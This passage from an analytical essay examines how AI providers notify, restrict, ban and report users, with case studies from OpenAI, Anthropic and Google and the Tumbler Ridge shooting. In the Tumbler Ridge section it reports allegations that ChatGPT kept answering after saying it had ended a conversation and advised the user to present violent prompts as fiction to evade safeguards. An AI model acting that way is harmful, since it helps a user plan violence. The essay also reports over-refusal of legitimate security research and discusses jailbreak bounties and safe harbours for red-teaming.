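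Providers should sample bans separately for each ground, because a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for the most serious accusations. Suppose a company banned 100,000 people for apparently planning violence and was wrong about 20% of them, but made no mistakes in its other 11.3 million bans. Its overall error rate would be below 0.2%, even though 20,000 innocent people would have lost their accounts as suspected attackers.

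## Telling users what they are accused of

A wrongly banned user often has a document that would clear them, but won't know to send it unless the provider explains what the ban was for. If the provider suspends the accountancy firm's employee who asked for 20 emails imitating a bank, its notice could tell him up to four things.

| What the notice gives | In his case | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|
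| The action | The provider has suspended his access | Rule out a technical fault and look for the appeal form |
| The rule | The ban on phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money | Argue that the rule doesn't cover what he did |
| The conduct | 20 imitation bank emails, requested on 13 May | Explain why he asked, or show that someone else did |
| The detection method | The score and wording that set off the classifier | Argue that the software is unreliable |

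A user suspected of generating phishing emails needs to know what action the provider took, which rule it believes they broke, and what conduct led to the decision. The conduct matters most. The user could probably work out the rule from a description of the emails, but the word "phishing" wouldn't tell them which of their conversations caused the trouble. They rarely need to know how the provider's software detected the emails, since their innocence depends on why they wanted them.

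When the evidence is something other than what the user typed, the provider needs to tell the user what it is. For example, if a provider thinks someone is in Russia because of their internet connection, that person can't explain the connection unless they know about it. It is enough to tell them that they appeared to connect from Russia on 3 October. The provider can keep the rest of its location checks secret.

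Notices can also identify the conduct but not the rule. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) describes asking OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon. He got a warning that the request might break the content policy and that further violations could lead to suspension. The policy listed eleven forbidden categories, including violence, politics and "shocking" content, and he had to guess which one applied. A year earlier, Twitter had removed his tweet looking forward to oil executives facing the death penalty and cited its rule against wishing physical harm on people, so he could find the exact clause and dispute it. Grimm is describing his own experience and is openly hostile to both companies, but he quotes both messages.

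### Article 17 and the Santa Clara Principles

Article 17 of the DSA requires a statement of reasons when a hosting service restricts a user over something they provided, though lawyers dispute whether this covers private chats. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, the statement must reach the user no later than the day the restriction begins. It must include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts
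- the facts the provider relied on
- any use of software to detect the material or make the decision
- the law or contract term involved, and why the material breaks it
- the ways to contest the decision.

Article 17 requires a provider to tell the user what action it took, which rule it applied and what conduct led to the action. If the provider used software to detect the conduct, it must disclose that but need not explain how the software works.

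*Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) explains three exceptions to the duty to give users a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA. The first is for deceptive commercial content. Husovec reads it narrowly, so someone who spreads war propaganda in bulk would usually still be owed reasons. The second is for users whose electronic contact details the provider doesn't have. The third applies when the provider is following an official order that meets the DSA's own requirements, because separate rules govern what the user learns. Husovec also notes that software may write the statements.

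Article 17 requires the reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that no benchmark or official guidance explains this phrase, so providers decide how much detail to give. But Article 17 also requires enough information for the user to appeal effectively, which is a more practical test. A notice that mentions only "suspicious signals" would surely fail it.

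Many of the reasons platforms file in the EU's public database are vague. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the material broke the rule. On a stricter reading, the number was 24. The sample is small, a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, and users may have received fuller notices than the database entries.

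The database's design may encourage vagueness. Platforms must choose a category for each decision, and one option is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues observe that this also describes every more specific violation. A ban notice that cites only "our usage policy" has the same flaw. Outsiders also can't use the database to check notices about private chats because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only online platforms have to file their statements there.

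The Santa Clara Principles are voluntary standards that human rights groups and academics launched in 2018 and expanded in 2021. Twelve major companies, including Google, have endorsed them. Under the principles, a company should send the user a notice that includes an excerpt or other details identifying the content, the specific clause it broke, and how the company learned of it, for example through software or another user's report. If a government was involved, the company should name the government body unless the law forbids it. The user should still be able to read the notice after losing the account.

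The Santa Clara Principles let companies make exceptions to notifying users, for example for spam, phishing or malware, if their rules set out the exceptions. Such an exception makes sense for an account that sends the same fake invoice to a million people. It suits an AI provider less well, because the provider often sees only a draft, and people who run security training write the same drafts as criminals do.

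### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell users

OpenAI's commitments vary from page to page. On its moderation page, OpenAI writes that it "may notify" users with details and reasons. On a help page about warnings and closures, it is firmer, telling users that the notice they received contains the reason and next steps. In April 2026, OpenAI described most enforcement as happening directly with the user, "making clear they have crossed a line", though users could be told this without learning which rule they broke.

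On its appeals page, Anthropic lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account in an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. It doesn't promise to tell users which reason applies to them or what they did. Its API warnings concern a business's whole account, so without an example of the suspected misuse, the business would struggle to work out which of its customers was responsible.

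Many users complain that their notices left out the rule they were accused of breaking, the conduct at issue, or both. These complaints are one-sided, since users may have omitted damaging facts and companies rarely discuss individual cases in public. They are better evidence of what the notices contained than of whether the users were innocent.

Amy writes in *The first story is personal* that Anthropic banned her father, a paying subscriber in California, over "suspicious signals" that indicated a violation of its usage policy. Neither the notice nor the final reply to his appeal, three to four weeks later, identified the rule or conduct at issue. She also complains that he couldn't export his conversations, but Anthropic's current help page offers banned users an export. She helped start No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign whose first demand is clear reasons for bans.

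Anthropic sometimes names the rule it suspects a user of breaking. Amir6 reports in *None-US Claude users* that a suspension email from June 2026 mentioned "suspicious signals" but also referred to the policy on supported countries, so the user at least knew to gather proof of location.

OpenAI's users describe similar gaps. In the forum thread *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, Sungat, a developer in Kazakhstan, says that OpenAI never cited a specific violation and rejected his appeal within a day. Users in two other threads, *What is the logic behind the account suspension?* and *Account Deactivated for "Cyber Abuse"*, say OpenAI accused them of "cyber abuse". That label narrows the charge, but it could cover anything from writing malware to testing one's own website.

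Sometimes users can't even tell what action the provider has taken. In *Account Deactivated*, a subscriber of three years reports that OpenAI first called the closure of the account an error and promised to restore it. Two days after the closure, OpenAI wrote that it was upholding its decision to issue a "warning", although the account was still closed.

Vague notices also let a provider change its reasons later. American courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, as Brandes explains. The agency may elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. Without a similar rule, a provider could accuse a user of phishing, receive proof that the emails were for security training, and then uphold the ban because the user had shared a password. If the provider finds a second violation during an appeal, it should send a new notice and let the user respond to it.

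### Reasons to withhold information

Providers' main objection to detailed notice is that it teaches evaders what to avoid. Suppose a scammer uses 64 stock phrases, and one of them always triggers a ban. Without any notice, he can find it in six tests by repeatedly trying half of the remaining phrases on an account and seeing whether it is banned. If the notice quoted the phrase, he would need only one test. But if it gave only the rule, the date and the subject, he would still need all six, because every phrase was part of the same scam on the same day.

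The objection is therefore a strong reason not to reveal the detection method, but a weak reason not to name the rule and the conduct. Real classifiers usually weigh more than one phrase, so a scammer may learn less than this from a quotation. But if he ran five scams and the notice described only one, he might conclude that the other four had gone unnoticed. The provider can reduce this risk by stating in every notice that the list of violations may be incomplete.

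More secrecy is justified when a single hint could be dangerous. In the pathogen case, telling the user which question caused alarm might show him which step matters most, so the notice should give only the dates and the general subject.

Providers disclose some of their detection methods. OpenAI's threat reports, for example, have described an email address and an obscure hashtag that helped it identify banned users. But OpenAI can choose which cases to publish and leave out the methods it still depends on.

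Detailed notice can also expose an informant. Article 17 requires a provider to name the person who reported a user only when this is "strictly necessary". Husovec gives the example of trademark infringement, where the accused needs to know who claims to own the trademark. Someone accused of posting child abuse images usually doesn't need to know who made the report.

Leaving out the reporter's name may not hide who made the report. Suppose a man uses a chat to plan to stalk his ex-partner, shows it only to her, and she reports him. If the notice mentions a report, he will know she made it. If the provider can find the chat, it can base both the ban and the notice on what he wrote, and treat her report only as the reason it looked. It should not give a false account of how it found the chat. If it can't find the chat, it has only an accusation that he can't answer without learning who made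 it, which isn't enough for a permanent ban.

The third worry is that notice could harm a police investigation, because a suspect who learns what the provider knows may destroy evidence or warn others. But closing the account also alerts the suspect, so withholding the reasons protects the investigation less than it seems to. If secrecy is essential, the police can ask the provider to postpone the ban, though the provider shouldn't agree if the user could get dangerous help in the meantime.

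When the ban can't wait, the provider can tell the user right away what action it has taken and which rule it believes they broke, and describe the conduct later. The delay should have an end date, and the police should have to justify any extension. Without an end date, the delay could become permanent because nobody remembers to end it.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act has no general exception for a provider that decides on its own to keep an investigation secret from the user. Husovec notes that an official order meeting the Act's requirements can delay or limit the explanation the user receives. Where Article 17 applies, a provider that wants to keep an investigation secret should therefore ask the authorities for an order.

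### Secret evidence in other fields

Lenders have to explain automated credit decisions but don't have to publish their formulas. Under US rules, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons, such as too little income, if the applicant asks. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Fraudsters can learn something from these reasons, yet lenders still provide them routinely. AI providers could likewise tell users which rule they are accused of breaking and what conduct led to the accusation.

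Governments have stronger reasons for secrecy, because their evidence may come from spies. The United States used to refuse to confirm whether someone was on its No Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from flights. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon held that this violated due process. It suggested giving travellers an unclassified summary of the reasons, or showing the secret reasons to a lawyer with security clearance. The government then began telling US citizens on the list that they were on it, and sometimes part of the reason. An appeals court upheld the new procedure in 2019, although the government still withheld some of its evidence from the plaintiffs.

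British courts use security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, who see the secret file and argue for the accused. After seeing it, they generally can't discuss the case with the accused without permission. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that special advocates alone could not make up for the secrecy. Terrorism suspects under control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews, had to be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

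The same minimum makes sense for a ban. If a provider must hide part of the evidence, it should give the user a summary that they can answer. Someone who took no part in the decision should read the full file and check that the summary is fair and that nothing withheld helps the user. This reviewer could also question the user, which special advocates usually can't do. Doing this for every banned spammer would be too expensive, but few cases should need it, because most users wrote the main evidence themselves.

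### Two notices for one phishing case

Suppose the accountancy firm's employee receives this:

> We have suspended your access because our systems detected suspicious signals that indicate a violation of our usage policy. If you believe this is a mistake, you can complete the appeal form.

He may think the problem is his VPN, a shared password or a question about a client's taxes. A better notice would read:

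> On 14 May at 10:20, we suspended your access because we suspect phishing. Your colleagues can still use the service. Section 4 of our usage policy forbids messages that trick people into revealing passwords. On 13 May, between 15:05 and 15:40, you asked for 20 emails that imitate a bank and ask readers to log in through a link. Our software flagged the conversation and an employee read it. We have not concluded that you sent the emails or meant to deceive anyone. If this was an approved test or training exercise, you can tell us who approved it and send any written instructions. You can also tell us if someone else used your account. The link below works during the suspension and lets you reply and download your files.

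If the notice tells a suspended user that the provider noticed 20 imitation bank emails, a user who wrote them for a training exercise can forward his manager's email about it. A scammer would learn the same fact, but he could have guessed it from the suspension. The notice doesn't reveal the classifier's score, the words that raised it, or any link to other accounts.

It does tell him what evidence might clear him, so he could forge a letter. The reviewer should therefore confirm the exercise with the firm, using contact details already on file instead of a phone number in his reply.

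A reviewer who has read the conversation already knows the rule, the date and the subject, so writing them down adds little work. Software could draft the notice, but a language model asked to explain a ban afterwards might invent a plausible reason, and automated checks might not catch it. Brandes tested four such checks on records of decisions and found that a false record could pass them all. The provider should therefore record the reason when it makes the decision and write the notice from that record.

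## Matching the sanction to the violation

The accountancy firm's employee may answer his notice by forwarding an email in which his manager ordered the training exercise. If the firm confirms the order, the provider should restore his access and clear his record. If he admits that he meant to rob the bank's customers, the provider should ban him. If he admits to something in between, such as sending one of the emails to a friend as a prank, a ban seems excessive and a warning is probably enough.

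Proportionality means that a penalty should be no harsher than the violation deserves and no harsher than needed to prevent another. Severity matters most, so a provider should never punish a ghostwritten essay as harshly as an attempt to grow a pathogen. Intent matters too, because someone who didn't know about a rule will often follow it once told. A history of proven violations justifies a harsher response, since milder ones have failed. The provider should also consider the harm to people who did nothing wrong, such as colleagues who lose access because one employee broke the rules.

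Uncertainty is a poor reason for a milder penalty. If a provider is 60% sure that a user is phishing, it shouldn't compromise on a lighter penalty. That penalty would be too harsh for an innocent user and too lenient for a guilty one. The provider should look for more evidence and, in the meantime, restrict the user only as far as the danger requires.

### Restrictions while the facts are unclear

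An interim measure is a restriction that a provider imposes while it checks the facts. It is meant to prevent harm, so it should depend on how dangerous the user might be rather than how much blame they might deserve. The provider should impose a final penalty only after finding that the user broke the rules.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the employee is a criminal. Suspending him would prevent all the harm he might do, but would cost him 20 units of harm if he is innocent. Blocking only his requests for emails would prevent 90% of the harm and cost an innocent user 2 units. If a real phishing campaign would do 50 units of harm, the expected cost of each option is:

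- suspension: 0.7 × 20 = 14
- blocking email requests: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 50 = 2.9

The narrower measure is much better here. Suspension is better only when the possible harm exceeds 420 units, which is why it is appropriate for the user asking about pathogens and a railway station. The units are invented, and no provider could measure them precisely, but the comparison shows why a provider should consider how much extra protection a harsher measure would bring.

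An interim measure also needs an end date, or it becomes a penalty that nobody decided to impose. OpenAI's restriction for suspected hacking through the API has one, since it lasts seven days. A provider should need a reason to extend such a restriction.

### What each measure costs the user

| Measure | What an innocent user loses | Where it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Little, unless it counts toward a later ban | A ghostwritten essay |
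| Refusal | One answer | One dangerous question in an ordinary chat |
| Slower service | Time, and perhaps a deadline | Heavy automated use |
| Less capable model | Quality, sometimes without knowing it | Suspected hacking, during a check |
| Loss of one feature | Any work that depends on it | Concert tickets forged with an image tool |
| Suspension | The whole account for a time | Signs that someone is preparing an attack |
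| Ban | The whole account, with no end date | Proven fraud |

Banned users often lose more than access, even though Anthropic lets them export at least some of their data. Withholding weapon instructions from an export makes sense, but withholding the user's unrelated tax notes doesn't. Northern Arizona University warns its staff and students that they can't load exported Claude data into another account, so a banned user has to rebuild any working setup by hand.

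Keeping a banned user's money works like an arbitrary fine. Someone who paid for a year and lost the account after a month would forfeit eleven months' fees, while a free user who committed the same violation would lose no money. Providers should normally refund the unused part, unless the user paid with a stolen card or owes them money.

Anthropic forbids banned users to open a new account or use another existing one, and forbids anyone else to give them access. A colleague who lets a banned employee type one question into her Claude account would break the rules herself. Enforcement against scammers would be pointless without some rule like this, but it also means that an ordinary person who loses one account is excluded from Claude for life unless an appeal succeeds. For all but the most serious violations, a provider could let people apply to return after a fixed period.

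### Anthropic's policy of 12 November 2026

Under the usage policy that took effect on 12 November, Anthropic may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access if it suspects a violation. ConductAtlas, a site that uses a language model to track changes in companies' terms, found that the earlier version listed only throttling, suspension and termination. Anthropic was already sending warnings, so the new wording probably describes its existing practice more fully.

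Anthropic's new wording is better than the old because it at least mentions the milder options. But the same suspicion can justify either a warning or termination, and Anthropic doesn't explain which violations usually lead to which measure. It has a reason to stay vague, since a fixed scale of penalties would let a scammer work out how much he could get away with. It could still publish typical ranges and keep the right to depart from them, as courts do with sentencing guidelines.

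The new policy also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Kimmins (2026) reports in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that Anthropic intends the rule only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. The rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. Kimmins points out that it's unclear how Anthropic will tell frustration from cruelty. Anthropic's main means of enforcement is still Claude's ability to end abusive conversations, which it has had since August 2025.

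Anthropic calls itself "highly uncertain" about whether Claude has any moral status, but banning a user certainly takes something away from them. Ending an abusive conversation seems proportionate, because it stops the abuse and the user loses only one chat. A ban would be easier to justify for someone who ran thousands of abusive conversations automatically, or who opened a new one each time Claude ended the last.

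### OpenAI's weaker model for suspected hackers

On 12 February 2026, a paying user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026). OpenAI's checks for hacking had probably rerouted the requests.

Rerouting suspected users to an older model was a good interim measure because they could keep working, and the older model was still useful for most programming. But OpenAI made the mistake of rerouting people before it had built notices into all its products. In a message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI only promised to add them. Users who don't know about the switch may blame their own code for the worse results.

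The restriction was also broader than necessary because OpenAI applied the checks to whole accounts. If a programmer tested one website for weaknesses, OpenAI could also reroute their requests for an unrelated accounting project. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

Users could report a mistake, or verify their identity to regain the stronger model. Verification is quick for someone with a passport to hand, but it requires users to give a company their identity documents to recover access they had already paid for. It is also weak evidence of legitimate use, since a passport doesn't show whether someone has permission to test a website. One angry user in the forum thread accused OpenAI of taking back access through "false triggers about cybersecurity".

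OpenAI published no error rate for the rerouting. It expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that doesn't show how many rerouted requests were innocent.

### Google's Antigravity suspensions

The same month, Google suspended users of Antigravity, its AI coding platform, for connecting outside tools, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw, to their Antigravity logins. The violation had little to do with dangerous content. These users were drawing far more on Google's Gemini models than Google had planned for. VentureBeat reported that Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind called this "malicious usage" that had badly degraded the service for others. He also acknowledged that some of the users hadn't known about the rule, and promised them a way to regain access.

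Some users claimed to have lost their whole Google accounts, but Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut off access only to Antigravity. The dispute seems unresolved. If Google did close whole accounts, it took away people's email because they had overused a coding tool, which is hard to justify as proportionate. The blogger DeepakNess thought that Google should have warned people first, especially those paying $250 a month.

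A warning would have suited the users who didn't know the rule. But the overload was already harming other customers, so Google had good grounds for acting at once. The narrowest response would have been to block the outside tools and leave Antigravity available. If Google couldn't do that quickly, a short suspension was a reasonable substitute.

Google then let suspended users appeal by promising not to use third-party tools again. On 27 February it reinstated everyone it had restricted for using them, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). It kept the rule but named Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as prohibited tools in its FAQ. This was a sensible outcome, because an honest user can easily make such a promise, and Google can respond more harshly if the user breaks it.

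Requiring users to promise to stop a violation works badly for people who deny it. In *Got banned from Antigravity for using OpenCode*, a thread on Google's forum, two users said they had never connected an outside tool, and one suspected that someone had taken over the session. They could regain access only by promising to stop something they said they hadn't done. An appeal form should let users promise to comply without admitting guilt, and let them contest the accusation separately.

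Reinstatement was also slow for some users. Users in the thread said Google had told them to expect an answer within 72 hours, but several had waited five or nine days, and one had waited 16. A Google employee had announced an automatic reinstatement earlier in the thread, so these users may have belonged to a later group of suspensions. The original poster regained access after about two days.

### When one user's violation shuts out a business

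Belo, the Argentine fintech company that lost more than 60 Claude accounts in April 2026, had built its daily work around Claude's integrations, skills and saved conversations. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), describes the suspension as abrupt and without a clear explanation or warning. Tom's Hardware reported that Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, concluded that a company should never rely on a single provider. Keeping a second provider is sensible, but it means paying twice and maintaining the same tools on both.

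Anthropic never said publicly whether one employee's conversation had triggered the suspension, so it's unclear whether this was a collective penalty or a software error. Either way, dozens of people lost access to their tools, though at most a few of them could have done anything wrong.

An employee of an agricultural technology company, writing as alpinisme, described a similar ban that month in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. About 70 colleagues woke up to emails suspending their accounts, according to the post. Each email offered a form for a personal appeal, so the employee first searched their own recent chats for a reason. They learned only through a Slack conversation that Anthropic had suspended the whole company without warning its administrators. This is one side of the story, but a notice like that would waste the time of 70 people who had nothing to explain.

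Anthropic's help page now distinguishes a user's own standing from their organisation's. If Anthropic pauses an organisation over "unusual activity", members in good standing see which organisation is on hold and can request a review. They can therefore tell that they aren't personally suspected, though they still can't use the organisation's account.

Collective penalties do more damage when the business serves the public. Suppose 5,000 people use a tutoring app built on an AI model, and one of them tries to write malware with it. Cutting off the app for a week would deprive the other 4,999 users of a combined total of almost 35,000 days of service.

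Safety identifiers, which are codes that identify individual end users, avoid most of this damage. If a business doesn't send them, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation over suspected hacking. That threat gives businesses a strong reason to send identifiers, but the 4,999 students had no say in the decision. OpenAI could protect them better by requiring identifiers from any app above a certain size.

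The malware writer could get a new identifier by opening another account with the tutoring app, so the business has to check for returning users itself. Identifiers are also less useful when OpenAI has no stored prompts to review, as with some business customers who have an arrangement called zero data retention. For these customers, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer, and can still limit the user or the organisation if suspicious activity continues.

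A provider can fairly cut off a whole business that exists to enable misuse, such as an app that advertises undetectable phishing emails. It can also do so if the business has ignored specific warnings about one customer, or if the danger is so grave that the provider can't wait to find out who is responsible. Otherwise, the business should get the same few days' warning as the accountancy firm.

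### Legitimate work that resembles an attack

Proportionality is hardest to apply to people whose job is to do what attackers do. In October and November 2026, this problem affected people who used AI to reverse engineer their own devices. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) draws on reporting by 404 Media about Codex users who received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One had been studying how Samsung smart TVs work. An OpenAI engineer said the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that a fix was coming. Claude users reported refusals but no bans.

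Some of these researchers wanted to know what their devices were sending to the manufacturers. They have begun moving to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers without a provider monitoring them. Harsh enforcement against people who pose little danger may therefore also make it harder for providers to detect the people who do.

Even routine programming can trigger enforcement. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes building a tool that let users of his own platform export their records. Enforcement software that can't identify who owns the data can misclassify bulk copying of account data as theft. A refusal or a question about ownership would have delayed this developer by a few minutes.

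Verified access is meant to settle such questions in advance. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals verified their identity online and companies applied through their OpenAI representative. OpenAI later said that vetted users of GPT-5.5 would get fewer refusals when they looked for vulnerabilities, analysed malware or reverse-engineered programs, but that it would still block malicious activity. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Approval for Blue covers only a particular person or service and particular products, and Red needs separate approval.

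Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program with the model Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described running into the new safeguards that month. He works in red teaming, attacking organisations' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, and argued that AI makes this work much faster. If attackers have that speed and defenders don't, the safeguards could make organisations less secure.

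Verification is fairer than banning people and reviewing the bans later, and it protects them before a deadline is at stake. It suits an employee of a security firm better than a hobbyist studying a smart TV, who may not have credentials or want to share identity documents. Being refused verified access is not evidence of misuse, so providers shouldn't treat unverified researchers as suspects.

These programmes mostly help people who use AI to test other systems. Researchers who test the AI itself have a different problem, because they have to ask a model for something dangerous to find out whether it will produce it. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They wanted a legal safe harbour, which would be a promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows the company's rules for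 disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect the same people from losing their accounts.

The second commitment is harder to keep because a researcher's jailbreak attempt looks much like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers beforehand, or giving suspended researchers an independent review afterwards. They objected to letting the company alone decide who is acting in good faith, because it could use that power against critics. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

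Companies have since paid for more outside testing, mostly under conditions they set. In August 2024 Anthropic announced an invitation-only programme that paid up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous subjects. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, but researchers had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

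Neither company's usage policy contains the general protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. OpenAI forbids safety testing it did not request, and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation. The research exemption in Anthropic's rule on cruelty doesn't cover jailbreaking. A psychologist who insults Claude to study how it reacts should therefore be safe, but she could lose her account if she also tests whether the insults make it give out dangerous instructions.

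The companies' best argument against a broad safe harbour is that every attacker would claim to be a researcher. That justifies conditions, such as registering the project beforehand and reporting any flaw privately before publishing it, but not banning someone who has met them. A safe harbour would protect the researcher's account, but the provider could still refuse to produce dangerous text. Requiring permission first seems right for research on pathogens, where a successful test could itself create a usable recipe.

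## Reporting users to the police

A provider that wrongly bans a security researcher can restore the account, but it can't take back a report to the police. Officers may search the user's home or seize their phone, and the provider has no say in what they do. The user may never learn of the report if the police decide not to act on it.

Federal law requires US companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. Reporting threats, such as a planned shooting, is mostly voluntary.

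### Reports that the law requires

Companies send the required reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police where the user seems to live. A large provider that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material, though OpenAI and Anthropic do so voluntarily. If the law required searches, courts might treat the providers as agents of the government, whose searches normally need a warrant.

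Between January and June 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content, and Anthropic sent 15,079 reports. OpenAI has far more users, so the difference is weak evidence of which service attracts more abuse. Neither company publishes how many of its reports were correct. The three categories in Anthropic's count add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained.

Matches with known images are fairly reliable because somebody has already examined the original. Reports from classifiers for new images are more open to doubt. If 5% of Anthropic's 2,018 such reports were wrong, the company would have accused an innocent person about 100 times.

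Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. According to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, about 20% of the referrals contained confirmed abuse material, and the police classed about 11% as false positives. The police also kept data on people they had cleared. These figures cover all kinds of online services and predate ChatGPT, so they can't be applied directly to AI companies.

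### The father whom Google reported

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. His toddler's genitals had swollen in February 2021, and a nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation. Mark took them on his phone, which copied them to Google's cloud. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

Two days after taking the pictures, Mark lost his Google account, including his email and photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. Google's software had flagged the pictures as possible new abuse images, and an employee who couldn't see the nurse's request had agreed. Google rejected his appeal.

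Google had also reported him. The police obtained a warrant for the contents of his account and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator couldn't reach him because his phone number and email no longer worked, and Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. He sent Google the police report that cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had gone through almost the same thing.

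Google's reports to NCMEC are easier to defend than its treatment of the two men's accounts. A company can't hold back a required report while it waits for a parent to explain, and the police cleared both men. But the law didn't require Google to close the accounts permanently, and Google had no good reason to ignore the police's conclusion.

In October 2022, Google promised to give more detailed reasons for suspensions and to let accused users submit documents from independent professionals or the police. Hill reported in November 2023 that a mother had recovered her account through the new appeals process after her young son used the account to upload a video of himself dancing naked. Mark would have had a much better chance of recovering his account under this process, though he would still have been investigated.

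### Tumbler Ridge, from the first chats to the shooting

By contrast, OpenAI chose not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar. Much of what outsiders know about her conversations comes from a lawsuit by Mark Stacey, whose wife, a school educational assistant, was one of the people she killed. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) describes the chat logs in his complaint. In December 2024, Van Rootselaar was asking for stories about torturing and killing fictional characters. By May 2025, she was discussing an attack on a real shopping centre, West Edmonton Mall, and asking about its security. ChatGPT refused and said it was ending the conversation, but then wrote 67 more replies in the same thread. Days later, she described a plan to attack an office complex in Calgary.

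OpenAI's software flagged the account, and in June 2025 staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not report her. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later explained that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

The plaintiffs allege that an OpenAI safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders vetoed the recommendation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). They also allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. OpenAI calls the claim about Lehane "absolutely false". No court has tested these allegations.

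On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, then reported it to the police. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports Stacey's allegation that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards.

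OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It told the court that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of the user's prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times, and that over 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any plaintiff. The lack of any mention of the school in those messages makes it less likely that OpenAI could have warned the school directly. But the refusals also suggest that the user kept asking for things ChatGPT wouldn't provide. How much this should have worried OpenAI in June 2025 depends on how many of the refusals came before the ban.

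Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's lawyers argue one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know that, because eight months passed between OpenAI's ban on the shooter and the attack. A call would at least have let the police visit her, look for guns and compare the chats with anything they already knew. The ban did none of this, and she was soon using ChatGPT again without OpenAI recognising her.

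### What changed afterwards

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary said OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local help for users in distress, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses.

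O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. This comes close to admitting that the old threshold was too high. But the claim is easy to make after a shooting, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI's public test, an "imminent and credible" risk, is too general. If Stacey's excerpts are accurate, Van Rootselaar had already named places and weapons, so the people who reviewed her account may have been looking for a date or for signs that she meant it.

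Stacey's lawsuit is one of 41 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, who has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. In December 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. A hearing is due on 11 February 2027. OpenAI has also denied any duty to warn in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

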